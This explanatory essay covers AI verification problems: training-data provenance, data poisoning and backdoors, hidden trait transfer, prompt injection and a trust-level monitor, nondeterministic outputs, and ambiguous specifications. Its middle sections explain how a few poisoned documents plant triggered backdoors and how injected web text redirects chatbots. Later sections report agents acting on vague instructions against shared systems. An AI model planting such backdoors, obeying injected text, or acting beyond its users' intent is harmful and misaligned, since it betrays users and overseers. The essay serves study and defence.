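The newest audit of these summaries is *GPAI Training Transparency*, by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The lab found 80 summaries but could not find one for another 46 models that it thinks should have one. It gave the developer Pleias an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, so a detailed summary is possible. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+.

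### Where the record breaks

Much of the text used to train language models is collected by crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. Many developers use Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies released in dated versions. In August 2026, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that most developers who named Common Crawl didn't give the version, so outsiders can't look up which pages their models trained on. No developer had listed the websites its own crawler visited, although the template asks for them.

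Datasets also pass through several people or organisations before they reach a developer, and their licence information can be lost or changed along the way. Longpre and colleagues documented this in 2023 for 1,858 datasets used in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. More than 70% of licences were unspecified on the sites that hosted the datasets. On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, 66% of the licence labels they analysed fell into a different category of permitted use from the author's own licence, often a more permissive one. They cut the unspecified share to 30% by finding missing licence information in the original sources.

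Licence information is still often missing from AI supply chains. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains that each run from a dataset to a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Among chains where all three had one, 37.5% lost some category of licence terms along the way. One small language model, used by 1,656 applications, has a permissive label, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence. An earlier audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), found that 96.5% of permissively labelled datasets lacked the licence text.

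A licence doesn't affect how a model behaves, but it is one of the easiest parts of a record to pass on, and losing it can have legal consequences. If licences are often lost within two steps, notes on how the data was filtered are probably lost at least as often. The chains cover only models whose developers declare their training data on Hugging Face, about 7.1% of the models there.

Machine-written text leaves a gap in the record of where training data came from, and better labelling of datasets can't close it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected. A developer who scrapes a page gets its address and the date, but not the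 name of any model that helped write it. Programs that detect AI text flag some human writing and miss some AI writing. Visokay and colleagues could correct for these errors when estimating the overall share, but a developer can't do so when judging individual pages.

Some developers train on other models' output on purpose, and even careful ones can lose track of it. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes a rule that only models with downloadable weights could generate the replies used in training. When the developers audited one version, they found two places where text from leading commercial models had entered the data. They also used Tamil Alpaca, a dataset labelled with a licence that allows commercial use, although it derives from a Stanford dataset whose licence forbids commercial use.

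### A few documents in a vast collection

Someone who wants to plant a behaviour in a model can exploit these gaps through data poisoning, which means adding examples to the training data to change what the model learns. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The model can then pass every test that lacks the trigger. If the trigger were eight random letters, a tester who knew its length would still have about 209 billion strings to try.

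Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data that an attacker controlled. Large models therefore looked safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would need to poison more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich.

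The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network). They trained each size on an amount of text suited to it, about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Into the text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They ran each combination three times, for 72 models in all.

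At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise the model, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. That model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

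The study shows that a tiny share of the data can be enough to change a model's behaviour, and that adding more clean data is not a reliable defence. It doesn't show that anyone could corrupt a finished commercial chatbot with 250 web pages. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might need more documents. The team also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. A similar backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text.

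The European summaries would not help much here. A site with 250 poisoned pages could easily be too small to rank in the top 10% of domains, and even a complete list of domains would only give investigators a place to start.

### Traits that a reader can't find in the data

A full record would let an auditor read suspicious documents, but in some experiments the documents contained nothing a reader could notice. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then sometimes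 names the cat as its favourite animal, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned cats.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small addition to it, but not when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, the trait was a liking for wolves. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves in about 9% of its answers. Afterwards, it mentioned them in 50% of answers when the prompt began with the same standard introduction as in training, and in 13% without it.

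These results make it less likely that traits spread unnoticed whenever one model trains on another's text. It's unclear whether they apply to OpenAI's models, in which Cloud and colleagues also found the effect, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method. An effect that nearly vanishes when the prompt changes is also hard to test for, because a tester who uses the wrong prompt may miss it.

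In November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. With these added, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps still produced no German, so longer training did not explain the change.

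Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation, which a little algebra can illustrate. Suppose a model's tendency to show the trait is the sum of two weights, *a* for the task (continuing a list of numbers) and *b* for the trigger (the name). In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so those examples require only that

a + b = 1

Training tends to put most of this on *a*, so the name alone has little effect in an ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they require *a* = 0. That leaves *b* = 1, which makes the name alone enough to produce the trait.

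The effect also appeared with a more worrying trait. The researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on a grading test, each with a prompt that asked for it. Under that prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time. The rate rose to 15.7% when the training mix included clean examples. The language models in these experiments were small. One learned to answer in German from poisoned data alone when there was enough of it, so clean data isn't always needed.

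An auditor who checks two datasets by training a separate test model on each could approve both and miss a backdoor that appears only when a developer combines them. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can also pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Text that arrives during use

A chatbot keeps receiving text of unknown origin after its training ends. The operator's instructions, a user's question, a file and several web pages may all reach it as one stream of tokens. The standard design of language models does not separate instructions from material to work on, so the model may follow a sentence on a web page that is worded as a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

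The independent researcher Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, accepts that nobody can fully prevent this inside the model, and moves the decision about actions outside it. Every input arrives through a channel with a fixed level of trust. The operator's instructions have the highest level, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. When the system combines several inputs, the result gets the lowest level among them:

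level(x₁, …, xₙ) = min(level(x₁), …, level(xₙ))

A small conventional program, the monitor, takes the task from the most trusted channel. It permits an outside action, such as sending a message, only if the least trusted input directing that action meets a set trust level. Adding an input can lower this minimum but never raise it, so a web page can't authorise an action, however it is worded. Shkolnikov checked the monitor's rules on 8,729 configurations of inputs and found no violation. He then extended the result to longer chains of inputs, using the fact that an added input can't raise the minimum.

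The proof doesn't depend on the language model, so it holds even if the model comes from a hostile supplier. But it assumes that nobody has compromised the operator, the monitor, the part that carries out actions or the party that assigns inputs to channels. If a web page enters through the operator's channel by mistake, the monitor will treat any commands on the page as the operator's own.

For the text of the answer, Shkolnikov offers measurements rather than a proof. The model first rewrites each less trusted input as plain facts without commands, then answers with every block of text tagged by its level of trust. In tests on a model with 26 billion parameters, this raised the share of injected instructions that the system resisted from 27% to 94%, but lowered its score on ordinary tasks from 77% to 73%. Attackers who adapted to the defence failed in 87% of 30 scenarios, though with so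 few scenarios the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%. In one failure, an injected instruction made the system write a haiku instead of summarising the relationship between two characters.

A false statement in a document can do damage even if it contains no command. When Shkolnikov planted plausible false facts in the documents, the system kept them out of 82% of answers with the defence and 67% without it, but the sample was too small to show that the difference was real. The monitor doesn't help with this because, like other limits on what an AI agent may do, it controls actions and doesn't check whether answers are true. If the operator has ordered the system to email a summary to a customer, the monitor will let the email go with the false fact in it.

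### How much provenance can settle

Data of known origin can still be wrong or incomplete. A carmaker that films streets with its own test cars can record the camera, time and place of every image. But a worker may still label a cyclist as a pedestrian, a camera may be slightly misaligned, and a year of footage from Arizona may contain no snow.

Clarke and colleagues ran a small experiment that resembles the labelling problem. They trained a simple image network on handwritten digits from a standard collection, so they knew the origin of every image. They put a white patch on 500 of the digits and labelled them all as sevens. The network then misread patched digits that were not sevens as sevens 9.8% of the time. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%. Because this was a deliberate fault in a tiny network, the result is little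 guide to how often such faults occur in real driving data. But a perfect record of the images' origins would not have revealed the fault, because it was in the labels.

The carmaker still has an advantage over the developer of a chatbot. When its car misreads a scene, engineers can find similar recordings, check the labels and film the street again. A developer working with scraped text can search for documents that may have contributed to a bad answer, but *DataDignity* (2026), which presents a tool for this, warns that a high ranking is evidence that a document supports the answer, not proof that the document caused it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) addresses a narrower question with cryptographic proofs of which data a fine-tuning run used. Such a proof could catch a developer who secretly added a dataset, but it would not detect mistakes in a declared one.

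The car's advantage shrinks once it is on the road. The carmaker knows which camera produced an image but doesn't control what is in front of the camera, and anyone can stand beside a road holding a stop sign. Similarly, the chatbot's operator can correctly label the channel a web page came through but doesn't control what the page says.

A proof about a trained network holds however the network got its weights, so training data of unknown origin doesn't rule out proof. Suppose engineers prove that a car's speed controller never commands more than 50 km/h for any input within a stated range. The proof covers every input in that range, including any that a saboteur trained the controller to react to, even if the saboteur supplied half of the training data. Harmlessness is too inexact to prove this way, so a chatbot's developers have to rely on samples of its answers and assume that no untested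 phrase would change its behaviour. Good provenance for the training data would give them some reason to believe that assumption, but most web-scale text doesn't have it.

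## Why the same prompt can give different answers

Samples of a chatbot's answers are weaker evidence than they look, because the same prompt sent twice may get two different replies. Developers build in some of this variation by having the model pick its words partly at random. Some comes from rounding errors that depend on how busy the server is, and the rest comes from changes to the model, its tools or its surroundings between requests.

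### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score for every token that could come next, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the choice varies. The program then draws a token at random with these probabilities, a step called sampling. Suppose the text so far is "The robotaxi stopped at the" and only three words can follow:

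| Next word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lights | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| kerb | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| crossing | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the program simply takes the token with the highest score.

Even random sampling can be repeatable. Computers usually generate "random" numbers from a starting number, called the seed, that determines the whole sequence, so the same seed gives the same draws. The manual for vLLM, a widely used program that runs language models, has an example in *Batch Invariance* that uses a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed and should give the same output every time.

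Users of commercial models often don't have these controls, so testers often can't switch the sampling off. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a request changes the temperature from its default. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse reasoning. Two later Gemini models ignore the setting, according to a blog post by the software developer Vincent Schmalbach about Google's migration guide.

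### Rounding and server load

Temperature zero should remove all the randomness, yet Anthropic warned in its 2025 documentation that results would not be fully deterministic even then. The reason is that computers store most numbers with a limited count of digits and round after each addition, which makes the order of the additions matter:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change any of the digits that the computer keeps of 10²⁰, so it is lost. In the second, the large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added, so it remains in the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives a less extreme example, in which adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

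He argues that a common explanation is mostly wrong for language models. The explanation is that a graphics chip runs many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. When he multiplied the same two tables of numbers a thousand times on such a chip, every result matched the first to the last bit.

In He's account, the order of additions changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service. When a batch is too small to keep the whole chip busy, the software may split one long sum into pieces and add up each piece separately. With a larger batch, it may leave the sum whole. The order can therefore differ for the same prompt between noon and midnight. The server as a whole is deterministic, since the same set of requests gives the same results, but a user can't see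 or control the other requests.

Other users can also affect the answer in models called mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. *DiFR* (2025) explains that limits on each subnetwork's capacity can make the route of one user's token depend on what other people have sent. Results can also vary with hardware, software and numerical precision, as Yuan et al. (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

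Rounding differences usually don't change the answer, because the highest-scoring token is far enough ahead, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a tiny change in the scores makes a model finish a sentence with "butter" instead of "eggs". The model then builds on that word, so the rest of the answer may change too.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small model one at a time, then ran the same requests in batches that changed with the load. The two answers to a request typically began with hundreds of identical tokens. After the first difference, most pairs of answers had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

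### One prompt, a thousand times

In his main experiment, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights. He set the temperature to zero and let each answer run for 1,000 tokens. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The two birthplaces are compatible, since Queens is part of New York City.

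He then replaced the routines that do the model's arithmetic with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the variation in this set-up, although the test covered only one prompt and one model.

The batch-invariant routines were slower. In a separate test with a much smaller model on one chip, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary routines, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after an improvement, still 62% longer than with the ordinary routines. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, another program for running models.

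The slowdown can be larger on a shared server. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and output fell to about 415. They propose generating text the fast way, then recomputing it in fixed-size blocks and discarding whatever doesn't match. Only requests that require repeatability go through this check, and more than half of them needed no correction. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps most of the ordinary routines and pads the batches so that their shape stays the same.

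Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in one go or in chunks, and may reuse stored results from an earlier request. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang under all these conditions. With the model Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons. With Gemma3-4B, every repeatable mode tested had mismatches, and vLLM's failed all 90 comparisons between chunked and unchunked prompts.

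Qin and colleagues therefore wrote a precise specification of repeatability. For a fixed model and set-up, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for the random draws must produce identical scores and tokens at every position that both runs reach. They built a system, Vosti, and used proof-checking software to prove that it meets this specification. The engine that schedules requests has about 14,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 65,000. Vosti also passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The guarantee holds only if, among other things, the chip and the program that translates code for it work as expected.

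Chatbots can be served in a way that makes their answers repeatable, but this isn't yet the norm. vLLM's batch-invariant mode is still in beta, and operators have to switch it on. Gond and colleagues describe its main uses as debugging and verification.

### Changes between one day and the next

A new version of a model is a different system, so a different answer from it is not, strictly speaking, nondeterminism. But a user who types the same words into the same website can't easily tell whether the model has changed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (April 2026) described weeks of complaints that Opus 4.6 had quietly become worse. Some users suspected that Anthropic had cut back the model to save computing power for other projects. The company denied this, but it did change the default amount of reasoning in its coding tool when it released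 Opus 4.7.

Fixed settings don't protect against such changes. Cohere, another developer, lets users set a seed but warns that updates to the model may invalidate it. According to Anthropic's release notes, the company's web search tool began returning more detailed data from US company filings on May 18, 2026. A user who asked the same model about a company's debts on May 17 and again on May 19 could therefore have received answers based on different data.

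On June 15, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and requests to them now return an error. Researchers can apply for continued access, but an ordinary customer who tested a product on one of these models can't rerun the test to compare results.

### What variation prevents, and what it doesn't

Variation makes failures hard to reproduce. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in an average of one out of every 200 runs of a prompt, and a user reports it. An engineer who tries the prompt ten times has about a 95% chance of never seeing the problem. If the operator runs a repeatable system and has recorded the full prompt, the set-up and the seed, the engineer can reproduce the failure in one attempt.

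Test scores also become harder to compare. Suppose a model's result on 90 questions of a 100-question test never changes, and it has an even chance of getting each of the other ten right. Two runs of the same model will differ by three points or more about a quarter of the time, so a three-point gain after a developer updates the model could easily be due to luck.

Variation between runs also makes outside audits harder. *DiFR* points out that if a provider's system is fully repeatable, a customer with a copy of the model can rerun a prompt and check that the answer matches exactly. Without repeatability, a mismatch may mean that the provider secretly substituted a cheaper model, or only that the two computers rounded differently.

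None of this rules out proof. Engineers can treat everything random as one more input, r, and prove that the output is acceptable for every value of it:

for all x and all r, M(x, r) satisfies P

For example, suppose a chatbot may reply only with one of the tokens "yes", "no" and "unsure". Before each draw, its operator can set the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity. Softmax then gives them a probability of exactly zero at any temperature above zero, so no seed can produce a forbidden reply. (The reply may still be the wrong one of the three.)

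A proof can also bound a probability. If an unwanted token never has a probability above p at any step, the chance that it appears in an answer of n tokens is at most n × p. For p of one in a billion and an answer of 1,000 tokens, that chance is at most one in a million. The hard part is proving the limit on p for every possible preceding text, and that difficulty doesn't come from randomness.

A similar argument applies to rounding. If rounding can shift each score by at most ε, then at temperature zero the model will choose a token whose score leads every other by more than 2ε, regardless of the order of the additions.

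### Repeatable but wrong

A repeatable system can give the same wrong answer every time. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that ignores the prompt and always returns zeros, which meets their specification perfectly. More realistically, a chatbot at temperature zero might state the wrong dose for a medicine. Repeatability would help an engineer find the error, but until then everyone who sent that prompt would get the wrong dose. Conversely, the first difference between the Feynman answers didn't make either one wrong.

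Repeatability also applies only to identical prompts. A fully deterministic model may give contradictory answers to "Who was Richard Feynman?" and "Tell me about Richard Feynman" because they are different inputs. This can happen even when the wording is unambiguous.

*Stochastic CHAOS* goes further and argues that forcing models to be deterministic does harm. The risk is clear at least in testing. In the three-word example, a tester working at temperature zero would see "lights" every time, while users at temperature 1 would get "crossing" 9% of the time. If "crossing" were a harmful answer, the test would miss it. Tests at temperature zero are useful for finding software faults, but testers need to use the same settings as users to find out what answers users will get.

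A robotaxi's braking controller does not need to draw words at random, and engineers can make it give the same command whenever it receives the same sensor data. But on the road it almost never receives the same data twice, because the light, the positions of parked vehicles, and the behavior of pedestrians change from day to day.

After a self-driving car nearly hits a pedestrian, engineers can rerun the same software on the recorded sensor data, which should reproduce the car's decisions exactly. The recording is less useful for testing a new version that brakes sooner, because that car would have been in a different place a second later. Its cameras would have recorded a different scene, and the pedestrian might have reacted differently.

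## Ambiguous instructions and incomplete specifications

Even a perfectly repeatable system can only be proved correct against a specification with one fixed meaning. In the formula M ⊨ P, the property P must be either true or false of anything the program might do. But people instruct chatbots and set rules for drivers in ordinary language, where one sentence can correspond to several properties or leave out an important condition. A program proved to meet one of those properties may violate another.

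### One request, several meanings

Suppose a user tells an AI calendar assistant, "Cancel my meetings with Sam on Friday." This instruction can be ambiguous in at least four ways, although most people would act on it without hesitating.

A request such as "cancel my meetings with Sam on Friday" can be ambiguous in several ways. "Cancel" could mean calling a meeting off for everyone or only removing it from the user's own calendar, and "on Friday" could describe either the meetings or the cancelling. The assistant needs context to tell which Sam the user means, and which Friday if today is a Friday. The request also leaves unclear whether to cancel a meeting of ten people that Sam happens to attend, and whether cancelling one session of a weekly meeting should end the whole series. Spoken requests can also be ambiguous because different phrases sound alike. *Trick or Neat* (2025), a study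 of how language models handle ambiguity, gives the example of "ice cream" and "I scream".

The grammar alone is enough to produce two incompatible specifications. Suppose today is Wednesday, the user knows only one Sam, and "cancel" means calling the meeting off. For each meeting m, the two readings are:

A: call off m today ⟺ Sam attends m, and m takes place on Friday

B: call off m on Friday morning ⟺ Sam attends m, and m has not yet taken place

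| Meeting with Sam | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 10:00 | Keep | Keep |
| Friday, 15:00 | Call off today | Call off on Friday morning |
| Next Tuesday, 10:00 | Keep | Call off on Friday morning |

"Cancel my meetings on Friday" can mean cancelling the meetings scheduled for Friday or waiting until Friday to cancel them. Most English speakers would choose the first reading, because people rarely schedule a cancellation. The choice is much less obvious in "Email my clients about the outage on Friday", where Friday could be the day of the outage or the day to send the email. Engineers could prove that an assistant follows the first reading in every case, but the proof would be no use to someone who meant the second.

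Ambiguity does no harm when one action is acceptable under every reading. If Aᵢ is the set of actions acceptable under reading i, the assistant can safely choose anything in

A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

An instruction about Friday's meeting may refer to one session or a whole series, but the ambiguity doesn't matter if the meeting is a one-off. When no action is acceptable under every reading of an instruction, the assistant has to guess or ask. Engineers could prove that an assistant only takes actions acceptable under every reading, but the proof would cover only the readings that somebody had listed.

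### Rules with unsettled edges

Rewording the request can remove the ambiguity about Friday, but it can't fully remove the kind of uncertainty that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described in his 1958 essay *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. Hart's example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that general rules have a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, and he later called this feature their open texture. The park authorities could add that bicycles count as vehicles, but it would still be unclear whether the rule covers a OneWheel, the one-wheeled board from Dietterich's example.

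Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied in the same year that even the core depends on what a rule is for. He imagined local patriots wanting to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it's doubtful that whoever wrote the rule meant to exclude it. A checker that tests for wheels and an engine would give a definite answer about the truck, but that answer might be wrong.

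A checker can apply only some traffic rules. It can compare a car's speed with a limit of 65 miles per hour, but California's basic speed law also forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" in the current weather, visibility and traffic. Engineers can replace such phrases with numbers, as safe-distance formulas do for the gap to the car ahead. They might set a limit of 40 miles per hour in heavy rain and prove that the car never exceeds it, but a court could still find that 40 was too fast on a particular night.

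### Hand signals and school buses

Drivers must obey a police officer who is directing traffic by hand, even when the lights or signs indicate something else. On November 20, 2026, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo announced a recall over how its cars respond to officers' signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, and then something briefly hid the officer from view. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped and reports that the recall covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. Waymo had finished updating the software two weeks before the announcement.

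It's easy to write a rule that would fail in this way. Here are two versions of the duty to obey a stop signal:

1. Stay stopped for as long as an officer is visibly signalling "stop".
2. Stay stopped until an officer signals "go".

If a van passes between the car and the officer, the first rule lets the car drive on and the second keeps it waiting. The second seems better, but it leaves the car stuck if the officer finishes work and walks away. Adding "or until the officer has left" would fix that, provided the car can tell an officer who has left from one behind a van. All of these rules are precise enough for a proof, and an ordinary driver has probably never had to choose between them.

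In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the motoring journalist Hogan raises more cases. Somebody who isn't a police officer might wave the car through a red light. An officer might divert the car onto a highway, where Waymo's cars are currently not allowed to go because the company suspended freeway trips that week after a ban in California. Hogan expects engineers to solve such cases one at a time, as they come up.

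Two clear rules can also conflict. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes such a conflict over school buses. Waymo's cars were supposed to stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, but also to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which included school buses. In August 2025 Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped for a bus, calculated that they might be blocking it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing. Police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions.

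Each rule was reasonable, but the software prioritized the wrong one. Waymo's update gave priority to staying stopped. The order of priority may not have been the whole problem, because in November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

### Whether language models notice ambiguity and ask

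A chatbot can ask what the user meant, which a car in moving traffic usually cannot do. But it first has to detect that the instruction is ambiguous.

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether language models recognize ambiguity. Its benchmark, AmbiEnt, has 1,645 examples annotated by linguists. It identifies ambiguity through entailment, or whether one sentence follows from another. For instance, "She moved the meeting on Friday" entails that the meeting was originally on Friday only if "on Friday" describes the meeting rather than when she moved it. When GPT-4 was asked to spell out the possible meanings, human raters judged its versions correct only 32% of the time, compared with 90% for those in the dataset.

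A model that notices ambiguity may not mention it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. When asked to judge the questions, most models correctly identified the ambiguous ones, often 60–80% of the time. When asked to answer the same questions, they nearly always did so without asking for clarification. Even the models that asked most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions, and supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask less.

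This gap is probably smaller than it looks. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success came from overusing that label. The instruction to answer also discouraged them from asking. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, are now old.

A wrong guess matters more when the model can act on it. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 69 tasks in running software systems, such as deleting an old branch of a project's code. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction and kept everything else the same. Some versions named the object exactly, while others used phrases like "the old one" that could mean several objects. The agents did not have to ask permission for each step.

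The agents became only slightly less likely to act as the target became vaguer. But when they acted, the share of runs in which they did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% with an exact name to 8.6% with the vaguest description. They acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to a shared live system (64.0%) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). The models differed widely in how often they asked, with DeepSeek-v4 doing so in 1.7% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 40%. None of the models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date.

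*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and tested each kind of missing information separately. Each of its 48 tasks had a full version and versions in which the goal, the context or the rules were ambiguous or missing. Five models, each running in four agent programs, attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs in all. A run succeeded if the agent completed the original task and followed its original rules. Nobody replied when an agent asked a question, so the researchers estimated how much a reply would have helped by substituting the same agent's results on the full version.

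| Instruction | Task completed | Rules kept | Success | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The agents in the last row never received the rules they broke, so they weren't being disobedient. Such omissions are hard to notice. An agent without a goal has an obvious reason to ask for one, but an agent that doesn't know a folder is off limits can finish the job without any sign that something is missing. Huang and colleagues also found that agents seldom asked when the rules were unclear. Asking better questions would therefore help agents much less with missing rules than with missing goals.

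Simply telling a model to ask more questions may not work. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted this way either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose training models with one reward for questions whose replies make the correct answer more likely, and another for asking when a query is ambiguous and answering when it isn't.

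### Turning prose into formal statements

Once a user has settled what they mean, someone still has to translate it into a formal statement. This is relatively easy in mathematics, because mathematicians already write precisely. Many now use Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean can check that a statement is well formed and that a proof establishes it, but it can't check that the statement is what its author meant.

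*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a standard theorem: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A compact set of real numbers K is one that is closed and bounded, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends.) The theorem asserts that

there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x)

This needs K to contain at least one point, which the English sentence leaves unstated. A translation without that condition is false, because an empty set has no point at which to reach a maximum. Another translation swaps the order of the first two phrases:

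for every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x)

This is true of any function, since x can equal y. Lean accepts all three versions as well formed.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often such errors occur by asking AI systems to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced well-formed code for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers examined all 67 well-formed translations that the judges rejected and confirmed 54 as real errors. Lean's error messages helped the agent produce more well-formed translations, but nearly half of the additional ones were judged unfaithful.

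One translation error came from a convention in Lean's mathematical library that someone reading only the English wouldn't suspect. The library uses the zero matrix as the inverse of any matrix that doesn't have one. The textbook statement was that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. In Lean, the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions but doesn't contain the identity. The three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so even experts may not agree on whether a formal statement is faithful.

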